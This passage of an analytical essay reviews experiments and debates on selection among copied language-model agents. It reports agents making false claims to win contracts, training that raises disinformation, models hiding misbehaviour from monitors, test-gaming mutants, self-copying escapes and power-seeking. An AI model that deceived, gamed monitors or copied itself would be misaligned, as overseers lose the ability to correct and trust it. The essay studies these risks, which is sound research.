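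Some of the popular "agents" may also have been people. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the site had little or no means of checking who ran an account, and they make no claim about who did. Even for accounts that ran on language models, they could not tell how much of a post came from the agent and how much from its owner's prompt. If owners wrote the posts that did best, the inequality on Moltbook would partly reflect the owners' skill at winning votes.

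## Selection experiments on language model agents

Moltbook did not copy the agents that became popular on it. A few experiments have added copying, or something close to it, by using success to determine which prompts, strategies or weights carry over to the next round.

### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues ran the closest test so far of competitive copying. Their 20 agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with system prompts reworded from one original. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency. In each of 25 rounds, all agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid no fine for mistakes but paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they output.

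Agents initially lost money at about the same rate in both markets. They answered 37 percent of problems correctly in the first round, so those in the market that fined errors lost an average of 215 units a round. Those in the market that charged for tokens used an average of 309 tokens each and lost 209 units. At these rates, an average agent would go bankrupt in about five rounds and be replaced by a reworded copy of a more profitable agent.

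Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with ten runs of a neutral control. The averages were:

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Final share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

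The prompts show how the agents changed. Where errors were fined, late prompts included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". Where tokens were charged, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In the last round with the token charge, the average agent still used 160 tokens to earn 100 units, so it was losing money. A longer run might have produced even terser agents.

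### What the neutral control revealed

In the neutral control, the software chose at random which two agents to replace each round and which to copy. Accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points. With only ten runs, this rise could be due to chance (p = 0.12 after correction for multiple tests), but Claude may also tend to add advice about working carefully whenever it rewords a prompt. In the Price equation, that tendency would belong to the second term, the change during copying.

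The control's 29-point rise indicates that selection did not cause all of the 57-point rise in the market that fined errors. Subtracting 29 from 57 would not isolate selection's effect, because the control replaced about 50 agents per run and this market only about 18. Rewording therefore had fewer chances to change this market's population. Final accuracy was still significantly higher than in the control, but the difference in token use, 443 against 383, could be due to chance.

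The market that charged for tokens is better evidence of selection. It replaced agents at almost the same rate as the control, but its agents' accuracy and token use fell, while both rose in the control. Selection must have outweighed any tendency for rewording to make agents more thorough.

About two thirds of the founding lineages disappeared from the neutral control runs by chance alone. But in 8 of the 10 runs that charged for tokens, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

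### A trait nobody priced

Accuracy collapsed because it was correlated with token use, which the token charge penalised, even though the charge did not penalise wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation was 0.82, so either trait accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the other. A language model usually does long multiplication better when it writes out the steps, which takes more tokens. The correlation was still 0.78 in the neutral control, so it came from the model and not from selection.

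Status-seeking could spread in the same way, much as dominance accompanied a weak stress response in the trout. Suppose that prompting agents to persist helps them finish difficult jobs but also makes them slower to yield a slot. An operator who paid only for finished jobs would then get more stubborn agents. The correlation could also be negative, since an agent that has learned to keep silent may be bad at pressing a claim. An experimenter could check for a correlation before any selection by measuring persistence and yielding in a varied population of agents.

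The arithmetic market could not directly favour rank-seeking because its agents did not communicate or trade, and each agent's pay depended only on its own answers. An agent prompted to dominate the others would have had no way to do so. Charging for computing power therefore selected for agents that used less of it, much as scarce processor time in Tierra selected for shorter programs. The result does not show what would happen if agents could take computing time from one another.

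Pilgrim and colleagues varied only prompts. Prompts take much less computation to pass on with changes than a model's knowledge does. Hintze tested whether a small pre-trained model, Qwen3-0.6B, could reproduce by teaching a new model from its own output. This took billions of tokens and days of processor time, and the new model acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Early selection among agents may therefore act mostly on their written instructions.

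### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents competed directly for a contract, and GPT-4o, playing the client, chose between them based on what they said. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other can finish in 10 days but charges $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, so both have a reason to lie.

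After a bidding session, an agent learned whether it had won, reflected on why, and rewrote its own instructions once. A separate auditor, also GPT-4o, compared its claims with its true abilities. The following averages cover six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose instructions neither allowed nor forbade lying:

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
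| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns containing a false claim | 48% | 63% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The agents lied in most sessions from the start, and rewriting made them lie somewhat more. Two human experts checked 50 sessions and largely agreed with the auditor about which turns were deceptive.

The rise in contracts won is harder to interpret. The client had to choose one of two bidders, but before rewriting, the reported win rates for the two bidding positions totalled no more than 12 percent for any model. It is unclear who won the other contracts. Even if the improvement is real, wins rose about sixfold while the number of false claims rose by only a tenth, so agents may have learned to make better offers or to choose their lies more carefully.

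In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues told some agents to compete honestly. With this instruction, two of the models averaged 5.3 to 5.4 on a measure of "deception intensity", compared with about 3.7 for agents without it. By the paper's own definition, this measure counts false claims, so the agents told not to lie made more false claims per session, concentrated in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues instead took the higher scores to mean that honesty could win but required more rhetorical effort. Since these agents were still making false claims, the test is weak evidence of how well honest bidding would have done.

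No agent in the experiment died or left copies, so the changes that the title and some of the conclusions describe as evolution were adaptations by individual agents. In the Price equation, the entire change would fall under the second term, for transmission. Ying and colleagues also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. To establish that, they would need a population of deceivers and evidence that a rare honest variant could not leave more copies than the deceivers.

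The paper also calls the unguided version of its experiment "neutral", which readers could mistake for a neutral control. The agents in that version still learned whether they had won. In a proper control, they would have rewritten their instructions after a random result, to test whether rewriting alone makes claims bolder.

Individual adaptation could still produce the variation that selection acts on. If an operator copied the agents that won the most contracts, the copies would inherit their rewritten instructions, including any advice to exaggerate. In this experiment the client never saw the finished work, so an agent could win a contract with a false promise and face no later penalty. An operator who checked the finished work before choosing which agents to copy might favour quite different instructions.

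### Training for approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated readers' approval to update the weights of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers compared two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most readers preferred and discarded the other. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

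This tests part of the theory of reputation, which predicts that self-promotion will spread when an audience sees only what an agent says about its work. The largest relative change was in Qwen's social media posts. After training that included readers' comments, Qwen's posts won 57.5 percent of comparisons with posts by the untrained model, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. One sales pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned.

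El and Zou tracked five kinds of harmful content in each of two models, and harm increased in nine of the ten combinations. Many of the rates were low, so a large relative increase could involve few messages. With the simpler training, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57 percent, but this was only from about 9 pitches to 15 out of 1,024. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, so pleasing an audience does not always require more falsehood.

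Competition may not have caused every increase. The Qwen sales pitches with 57 percent more misrepresentation won only 50.1 percent of comparisons with the untrained model's pitches, so they were less accurate but not noticeably more persuasive. Training a model on its own output may in itself make its claims less accurate. El and Zou could have tested this by training a model on randomly chosen messages as a neutral control.

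The sales pitches, at least, were also tested on people to see whether they shared the simulated readers' preferences. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56 percent of the time. An operator who selected agents for customer approval might therefore get more persuasive pitches and, with some models, a larger number of false ones. But the training selected messages rather than whole agents, and no population of models competed to survive.

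### Donors and survivors

An earlier experiment, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), had both interacting agents and a rule for which of them survived. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and met in random pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair could give away any part of its resources, and its partner received twice that amount. Agents would finish with 10 units each if nobody gave anything, and with an average of 30,720 if everyone always gave everything.

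Agents never met the same partner twice, so a donor could not expect its partner to repay it. The donor could see how much the partner had last given to someone else, and what that recipient had given before. A generous agent could therefore gain a reputation that encouraged later partners to give it more.

The six richest agents survived each generation, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous in three of five runs. Those running on GPT-4o became slightly less generous in all five, and those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting change. The Claude agents' initial generosity seems to have mattered. Their first generation gave away 50 to 54 percent of its resources in the three runs where generosity increased greatly, but only 44 and 47 percent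 in the other two.

In a variant, agents could punish a partner by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the partner's. Claude agents did so in 0.06 percent of encounters, and their average wealth rose. Under the same rules, Gemini agents did so in 14 percent of encounters and became poorer. The threat of punishment may not have caused the Claude agents' gain.

Selection may have played only a small part in Claude's growing generosity. In six of the ten generations of the best run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, an effect Vallinder and Hughes describe as quite weak. Claude newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o newcomers were often less generous. Each model may therefore have shifted its strategies in a particular direction whenever it rewrote them, regardless of which agents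 survived. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule this out, and Pilgrim and colleagues added their neutral control partly for that reason.

These four experiments differ in ways that affect what they can show about selection:

| Experiment | What was inherited | What decided survival | Did agents interact? | Was there a neutral control? | What spread or grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
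| Pilgrim and colleagues | A reworded system prompt | Avoiding bankruptcy; profit decided who could be copied | No | Yes | Careful working or brevity, depending on the market |
| Ying and colleagues | Nothing; each agent rewrote its own instructions | No agent died or left copies | Yes, as rival bidders | No | Success in bidding and, to a lesser extent, false claims |
| El and Zou | Weights trained on preferred messages | Readers' approval, which selected messages and not agents | Only through rival messages | No | Persuasion, usually with more harmful content |
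| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies that newcomers read and changed | Being among the richest half | Yes, by giving and sometimes punishing | No | Generosity in three of five Claude runs |

None of the four experiments measured a disposition to seek status. The closest evidence is the false claims in the bidding experiment, but these served the agent's task of winning the contract.

### Selection on attitudes

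Later experiments have studied selection on dispositions more directly, by assigning agents an attitude and recording which attitude spread. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player scores more by betraying the other, but both players score more if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Twelve agents competed, and those with higher scores were more likely to be copied, until every agent had the same attitude.

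Without selection, an attitude's chance of taking over in such a population equals its starting share, so separate control runs are unnecessary. When a third of the agents started out aggressive, aggression took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs, depending on the model and the wording of the request. Chance alone would give 33 percent, so selection worked against aggression in every case.

This protection mostly disappeared when two thirds of the agents started out aggressive and the software reversed 10 percent of all moves at random. Aggression then took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs, compared with 67 percent expected by chance. Random reversals may lead a cooperative agent to punish a partner for an unintended betrayal, which reduces the benefit of cooperating. Asking the models to criticise and improve their strategies also narrowed the score gap between aggressive and cooperative agents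 for all four models. Selection against aggression might therefore be weaker when the aggression is more skilful.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much less favourable results for cooperation in larger groups. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant whose strategy was either selfish or aimed at the good of the group. Users tended to copy the model and attitude of others whose assistants earned more. The assistants played three games about shared resources, in groups of 4 or 64, and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

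| Game | Group-minded assistants, groups of 4 | Group-minded assistants, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% |

The effect of group size fits the theory of selection between groups. If half the assistants are group-minded and groups form at random, about 6 percent of groups of four will have no selfish member, and these groups can do very well. A group of 64 with no selfish member would almost never form. The contrast with Zúñiga Bolívar's result may have a related cause, since an agent can retaliate against a partner that betrayed it in a two-player game but not against one of 63 anonymous others. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open why the two results differ.

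These selfish assistants competed by drawing on a shared service, not by trying to outrank each other, so their spread is not evidence of status-seeking. The experiment suggests that copying successful agents can spread overuse of a shared service even if no agent gains rank.

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) placed eight agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer society, where they could talk, hunt together, share food, rob, fight and reproduce. Two agents cared only about themselves, two about their kin, two about anyone who cared in return, and two about everyone. Offspring inherited their parent's type exactly. The selfish type survived to the end of only 4 of 20 runs, compared with 12 for the type that cared about everyone, 10 for the reciprocators and 8 for the kin-focused type.

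Making food scarce did not help the selfish type, which survived in only one of the four runs with scarce food. Selfish agents sometimes attacked one another because they expected no help from their own kind and saw each other as dangerous rivals. Reciprocators did best under scarcity, surviving in three of the four runs by sharing with one another and excluding free-riders. Four runs is a small sample, and with only two founders of each type, a type could easily die out by chance. A neutral control with random deaths and births would have shown how often that happened.

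The selfish agents also had a disadvantage that copied software would not share. Zhou and colleagues defined them as parents that give their offspring no care, but newborns in the simulation start with very little health and usually need food from a parent. A copied agent can work at full strength immediately, so neglecting its copies would not harm its lineage in this way. The simulation also recorded only which moral types survived, not whether any agent tried to rise in rank.

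*TerraLingua* (2026) likewise gave language model agents limited energy and lifespans and let them reproduce. The agents could also leave written objects that outlasted them. They developed cooperative norms, divided up work and tried to set up forms of government. Later agents could use the objects earlier ones had left, so an arrangement could outlive its founders without being passed from parent to offspring. The appearance of such arrangements does not show that any inherited disposition had become more common.

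## Breeding or natural selection: the dispute over the biological comparison

In nearly all of those experiments, researchers wrote the rules that decided which agents, strategies or messages carried over. People disagree about whether AI companies and their customers will keep similar control over deployed agents. If they do, species that people bred for useful traits, such as dogs and wheat, may be better guides to how copied agents will develop than species known for their dominance hierarchies, such as hens and hyenas.

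### From competition to selfishness

The argument that Dan Hendrycks made in 2023 has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies and armies compete, so they adopt whichever AI agents work best and let them make more decisions with less oversight.
2. These agents differ, pass features on to later agents and spread at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for selection.
3. Selection tends to favour variants that spread at others' expense. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or where others return favours, and these are unlikely to protect people from AI that surpasses them.
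4. Therefore, the most influential agents will tend to be selfish and to seek power.

"Selfish" here describes an agent's effects, not its motives. An agent that gets itself copied at others' expense counts as selfish even if it has no wish to spread.

This kind of selfishness need not involve rank. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates far more intelligent hosts. The virus spreads at their expense without having any rank among other viruses. So even if all three premises are true, copied agents might become parasites or cheats instead of status-seekers.

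AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* supports the third premise by arguing that selection on information has no mechanism like altruism between relatives. This claim is too strong when applied to how agents treat one another. Hamilton's rule applies to any heritable variant, so copies that carry the same instruction could evolve to help each other if they competed in a wider population. This would not protect people, because they do not carry the instruction.

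### People as breeders

Boudry and Friederich mainly object to the third premise. Lewontin's conditions hold whether nature or a breeder does the selecting, so they apply to spaniels as much as to wolves. But people often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of selection to show that AI is subject to it, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection without a breeder.

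Their test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI passes easily, because people decided what to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself.

Domesticated AI need not be safe. An army could breed AI to be as lethal as possible while controlling every copy, much as people have bred some dogs to fight.

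Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI development is a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Engineers can redesign an AI system in one large step, whereas most organisms evolve in small steps. Companies also borrow one another's ideas, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens selection between lineages.

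Borrowing may have the opposite effect on a single instruction. Suppose one lineage on the 100-slot cluster does well because its prompt includes "never release a slot". If the operator pastes that instruction into every other agent's prompt, the lineage loses its lead, but the habit spreads to the whole cluster in one night.

Boudry and Friederich concede that their reassurance depends on continued control. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI could gravely endanger human societies if it copied itself without supervision and competed for computing time and money, a scenario they call "going feral". Even then, selection might not be blind, because AI that can plan could direct its own evolution.

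### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the journal PNAS published *Evolvable AI* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* accepts the distinction but denies that current techniques are bringing ecosystem scenarios close. PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's response, followed in July by a reply from the three researchers.

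The first disagreement is about whether breeding AI for intelligence will erode human control. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that the comparison with livestock is too comforting, because selecting animals for fur colour or the taste of their milk does not make them harder to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, whereas people can control other species because they have more of it. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is a good reason to doubt that ability by itself brings a wish to dominate, but a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with tools and accounts could act on such a wish.

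Control may also be less centralised than the word "breeder" suggests. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, so hobbyists, customers and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of people with different preferences produced most dog breeds and medieval crops without a central programme. On this view, having many different breeders makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish.

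The effect of customers' choices on AI agents depends on how varied their preferences are. If most customers keep whichever agent finishes a job soonest, thousands of separate choices will push agents in the same direction. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, copying higher earners usually made selfish assistants the majority.

An agent can also pass through several rounds of selection. After a company trains it to be docile, a social media platform may keep the versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may keep those that evade filters. Müller and colleagues expect these later rounds to bring back selfish traits. Boudry accepts that the later rounds could do harm but blames the people who do the selecting, and compares them to tobacco companies that made cigarettes as addictive as possible. But if customers reward agents that push ahead of others, agents will probably get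 pushier, regardless of who is to blame or whether we call the process breeding.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues add that breeders can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose an agent seizes other agents' slots in one run out of 10,000. A thousand tests would miss this about 90 percent of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), but a million runs in ordinary use would include about 100 seizures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that there is some risk but points out that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. However, an operator may have made thousands of copies of a dangerous agent before noticing the mistake, whereas a farmer who misjudges a bull has only one dangerous animal.

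They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that it gives AI leverage over people, which could help AI gain the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry regards the lies of current models as only the appearance of deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings leaves more offspring if the markings work, but a deployed model's spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

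This may be true of a chatbot whose developer ignores its individual conversations, but it is not true of every agent. If an operator copied the most successful bidders from Ying and colleagues' experiment, a false claim that had won a contract would make the bidder more likely to be copied, just as the moth's markings help the moth reproduce.

### How near open selection is

Müller and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that the danger is close. In one, AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. In the other, models made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the machines that hosted them. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. Self-copying does not guarantee evolution. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses multiply without any source of variation, so selection cannot improve them. An escaped agent that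 edited its own prompt would have a source of variation.

The April paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, while people have always controlled AI. Müller and colleagues replied that they had instead meant that people knew the routes by which such a disease could emerge, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route in advance, for diseases or for AI.

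The three authors also invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty should not delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the benefits people lose by avoiding a technology, such as nuclear power. Both sides nonetheless support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Escaped agents would be hard to eliminate, because imperfect clean-ups tend to leave behind the copies that are better at evading them. Suppose a million unauthorised copies are running, and 100 of them are a variant that hides well. Each clean-up removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. After three clean-ups, about one ordinary copy and 12 or 13 hidden ones remain, so the variant's share has risen from 0.01 percent to about 93 percent. Boudry expects an arms race like the long one between malware and the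 defences against it, with neither side winning permanently.

Such clean-ups would select for evasion, which may conflict with status-seeking. An agent that survives by passing for an ordinary program would gain little from openly competing for rank. Tierra, which Müller and colleagues use as an example of open selection, produced parasites but no reported hierarchy.

Agents bred for docility might also keep some of it after escaping. A commenter on Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs are not wolves and are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. In Lo and Zhao's model, however, good behaviour established through human control gradually erodes once the restrictions end, unless people's responses continue to favour it. A feral population might therefore start out docile and become less so.

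### Who decides which agents get copied

Lo and Zhao, in a draft dated 18 November 2026, judge that people still have considerable influence over which AI systems get deployed, funded and replicated. Developers decide which models to train and release, and customers affect which ones developers keep by choosing which to pay for. Harris makes a similar assumption in the model where people control fitness by allocating computing power.

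People have less direct control over individual copies. Lo and Zhao report that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. A manager can approve a project of that size but could hardly decide whether each agent should get another hour of computing time, so software or other agents would have to make many of the smaller decisions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses software to develop and select coding agents. It takes an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on the benchmarks SWE-bench and Polyglot. Müller and colleagues think such techniques are moving closer to open selection. Boudry disagrees because people set the benchmarks, and an agent's results on them largely determine whether it produces offspring. Both descriptions are accurate, because people choose what counts as success and the software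 applies that standard without a person judging each agent.

Agents already have some influence over one another's work, as they did on OpenAI's message board in July 2026. Residents of the Emergence AI towns could also vote to create new agents. Neither case shows that agents can control copying.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a more precise test than asking whether people are in charge. They would check a system for five properties:

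- it can create new instances autonomously
- prompts, memories, tools or other parts persist and pass to later agents
- something varies those parts, for example by rewriting or further training
- rewards, benchmarks, market performance or survival favour some variants
- the agents can reach outside systems such as browsers or cloud services

Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market had inheritance, variation and selection, but its agents could not copy themselves or access external systems. OpenAI's agents accessed external systems in July and left a message board that later agents used, but they did not copy themselves. Rana and Singh also cite an agent that can refine its own prompt, memory, skills and subordinate agents during a continuous run. If an operator copied that agent at the end of the run, the copies could inherit changes that no person had reviewed. Rana and Singh would therefore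 require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and other parts.

### Breeding a trait by accident

A breeder can control all reproduction and still produce an unintended trait. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning the change. The 100-slot cluster is also a case of breeding, because its operator wrote the copying rule, but the operator may know nothing about how the agents earn their money.

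Suppose the 200 agents share an outside service during the morning trial, and it can handle 2,000 requests. Forty agents push ahead in the queue and get 12 requests served each. The other 160 share the remaining 1,520, or 9.5 each. If earnings depend on requests served, the 100 survivors will include all 40 pushy agents and only 60 of the rest. The pushy share rises from 20 to 40 percent in one round. Total output is still 2,000 requests, so the operator would see no change in the accounts. If each agent had its own queue, pushing ahead would bring no advantage, and any effort spent on it would put the agent at a disadvantage.

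Boudry and Friederich say that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The shared queue offers one possible reason, but only where an agent's results depend on what it takes from others.

An operator who did notice could monitor the agents and delete those caught pushing ahead. If the operator catches a fraction d of the 40 pushy agents before the ranking, 40(1 − d) of them remain among the 100 survivors. In this example, breeding against pushiness works only if the operator catches more than half of the pushy agents every night, because otherwise their share does not fall below the original 20 percent.

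Selection can also make a screening test unreliable. Rainey (2023) recounts a case from Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and mutate. To stop fast-growing mutants from taking over, the computer scientist Charles Ofria measured each mutant's growth in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it grew faster than its parent's type. This worked until some mutants began to pause their growth in the test environment. They passed the test, returned to the main population and came to dominate it.

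The Avida case also helps to answer Boudry and Friederich's objection that AI which hides its selfishness from breeders must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. Ofria's programs needed no motive, because mutation made some respond differently to the test environment and the test favoured those mutants. By the same process, agents that yielded only when they detected a monitor could spread without any agent planning to deceive it. However, Avida is not a pure case of breeding, because the programs copied themselves and Ofria controlled only which mutants survived.

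Training can have a similar effect. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models concealed the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Boudry cites an argument by Will Rinehart that competition has made companies build better-aligned models, which score higher on alignment tests. Those scores are encouraging, but models could also score higher by concealing misbehaviour.

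Harsher penalties do not always help. In their model, Lo and Zhao found that genuine compliance is favoured only if penalties are strong enough to discourage misbehaviour but not so strong that evasion becomes more attractive. This can happen when a monitor makes mistakes. Suppose that yielding costs an agent 2 units, and the monitor still wrongly penalises it 10 percent of the time. Pushing ahead costs nothing but brings a penalty 60 percent of the time. Gaming the monitor costs 3 units and cuts the risk to 2 percent. With a penalty of P, the average losses are:

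- yielding: 2 + 0.1P
- pushing ahead: 0.6P
- gaming the monitor: 3 + 0.02P

Yielding is the best option only when P is between 4 and 12.5. Below that range agents do better by pushing ahead, and above it they do better by gaming the monitor. Reducing wrongful penalties would widen the range.

### Docile towards whom?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that AI has no drive to dominate because users' demands select it for usefulness. Animals had to compete for resources, so they evolved a drive to acquire them and to keep rivals away, which in social species led to pecking orders. Heylighen considers AI more likely to become submissive and warns that the resulting sycophancy can reinforce users' delusions or other unhealthy beliefs.

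Heylighen adds that organisms must constantly maintain themselves, while AI does nothing to keep its electricity on. That is a fair description of a chatbot, but less so of agents that must earn their own computing time, such as those in the Emergence AI towns. Even there, the need to recharge came from the set-up, not from an inner drive.

Usefulness to people also does not guarantee deference to other agents. Boudry and Friederich mention that some fighting dogs are vicious towards other animals and towards people other than their guardian. Someone who uses an agent to buy scarce concert tickets may want it to obey its owner but beat every other buyer's agent to them. If customers kept the agents that got them tickets, selection for usefulness could favour pushiness.

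When all the agents on a cluster serve one owner, conflict between them wastes that owner's money, so an owner who measures the output of whole teams has a reason to breed for peaceful agents. When agents serve different owners, each owner may benefit from an agent that delays the others. Heylighen's argument is therefore stronger for how agents treat their own users than for how they treat rivals, especially since Heylighen traces dominance in animals to the same kind of competition for resources.

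### Animals and copied agents compared

Some differences between animals and copied agents should make rank more valuable to agents, and others should make it less so. The judgements in the last column come mostly from theory and simulations rather than direct tests.

| Difference | Animals | Copied agents | Expected reward for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mating | High rank can bring more mates | Agents do not mate; a rule decides which ones the software copies | Lower, unless the rule favours the top-ranked |
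| Injury | Losing a fight can cause lasting harm or death | A loser may only waste some budget, and a saved copy can replace a ruined agent | Lower, because rivals with little to lose have less reason to yield |
| Exact copying | Most relatives share only part of their genes | Copies can be identical | Lower among copies that compete in a wider population; little change where they compete for fixed slots |
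| Inherited learning | Genes do not pass on the effects of past wins | A copied memory can pass them on | Higher, if the copies meet rivals that still yield |
| Outside schedulers | Animals usually settle access among themselves | Software can allocate computing time | None if the scheduler ignores rank and conduct; higher if it gives priority to titles |
| Identity marks | Animals often have to remember one another | Names, numbers and job titles can be visible to everyone | Higher with lasting marks; lower if copies look alike |
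| Speed | A generation takes weeks to decades | A generation can take minutes or a night | Unchanged per round, but the effects build up sooner |
| Sharing of traits | Most animals inherit almost entirely from their parents | An operator can paste one agent's instruction into another | Lower for the first lineage, because its rivals soon have the same habit |

An outside scheduler can make several of the other differences irrelevant. If it assigns slots by lottery, for example, visible titles, inherited memories and fights that do agents little harm don't affect who gets a slot.

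Rapid copying alone would mostly produce identical AI agents, because computers copy files with very few errors. Cells also make few errors when copying DNA, but over enough generations those errors supply natural selection with new variants. Boudry and Friederich cite an estimate that cells with nuclei make at most about one error per ten billion base pairs in each generation. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that AI could evolve much faster than organisms by inheriting acquired traits and making deliberate improvements. The pace would then depend on how quickly people or software could write and test new variants.

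### Power as a means

Agents might seek power even if nobody had copied or selected them, because resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. AI researchers call this argument instrumental convergence.

The same reasoning can apply to rank. An agent with an urgent job on a crowded cluster might try to become coordinator so that it could schedule the job first. It could do this even if none of its ancestors had gained from doing so, and it would count as seeking status in the sense used here only if it put in more effort than the job required. The main coordinator among OpenAI's agents in July fits this pattern.

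Heylighen objects that no agent could search through every possible route to a goal. Even a 500-word answer from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible versions. A language model avoids this search by choosing steps that seem plausible given what humans have written, and human norms rule out absurd steps such as turning people into paperclips.

This objection is reasonable if an agent tries to foresee and remove every obstacle, but seeking rank does not require such a search. Human writing is full of people who ask for larger budgets or take charge of teams, so a language model may assign these steps a fairly high probability. Human norms also do not reliably exclude harmful steps, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows.

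Boudry distinguishes two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have lasting drives that they carry between situations, while AI goals are narrow and depend on the task. In Quillette, Boudry also says that instrumental convergence relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. If an agent's interest in rank ends with its task, it has no lasting disposition to seek status. But if the task runs for months, the agent could still have time to do much of what a status-seeker would do.

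If agents seek rank only as a means to complete a task, the first generation should already seek it wherever it helps, and should stop when it no longer helps. If selection is responsible, rank-seeking should become more common over many rounds of copying, and should increase more than in a control without selection.

Selection could also turn taking charge from a means of earning slots into a disposition. Heylighen describes how evolution gave animals internal preferences that stand in for the consequences of their actions, such as a dislike of bitter food, which is often poisonous. The animal need not know about the poison. If taking charge usually helped agents earn their slots, an agent prompted always to take charge might leave more copies than one that used part of its budget to work out whether it should. Its descendants would then try to take charge even when it did not help.
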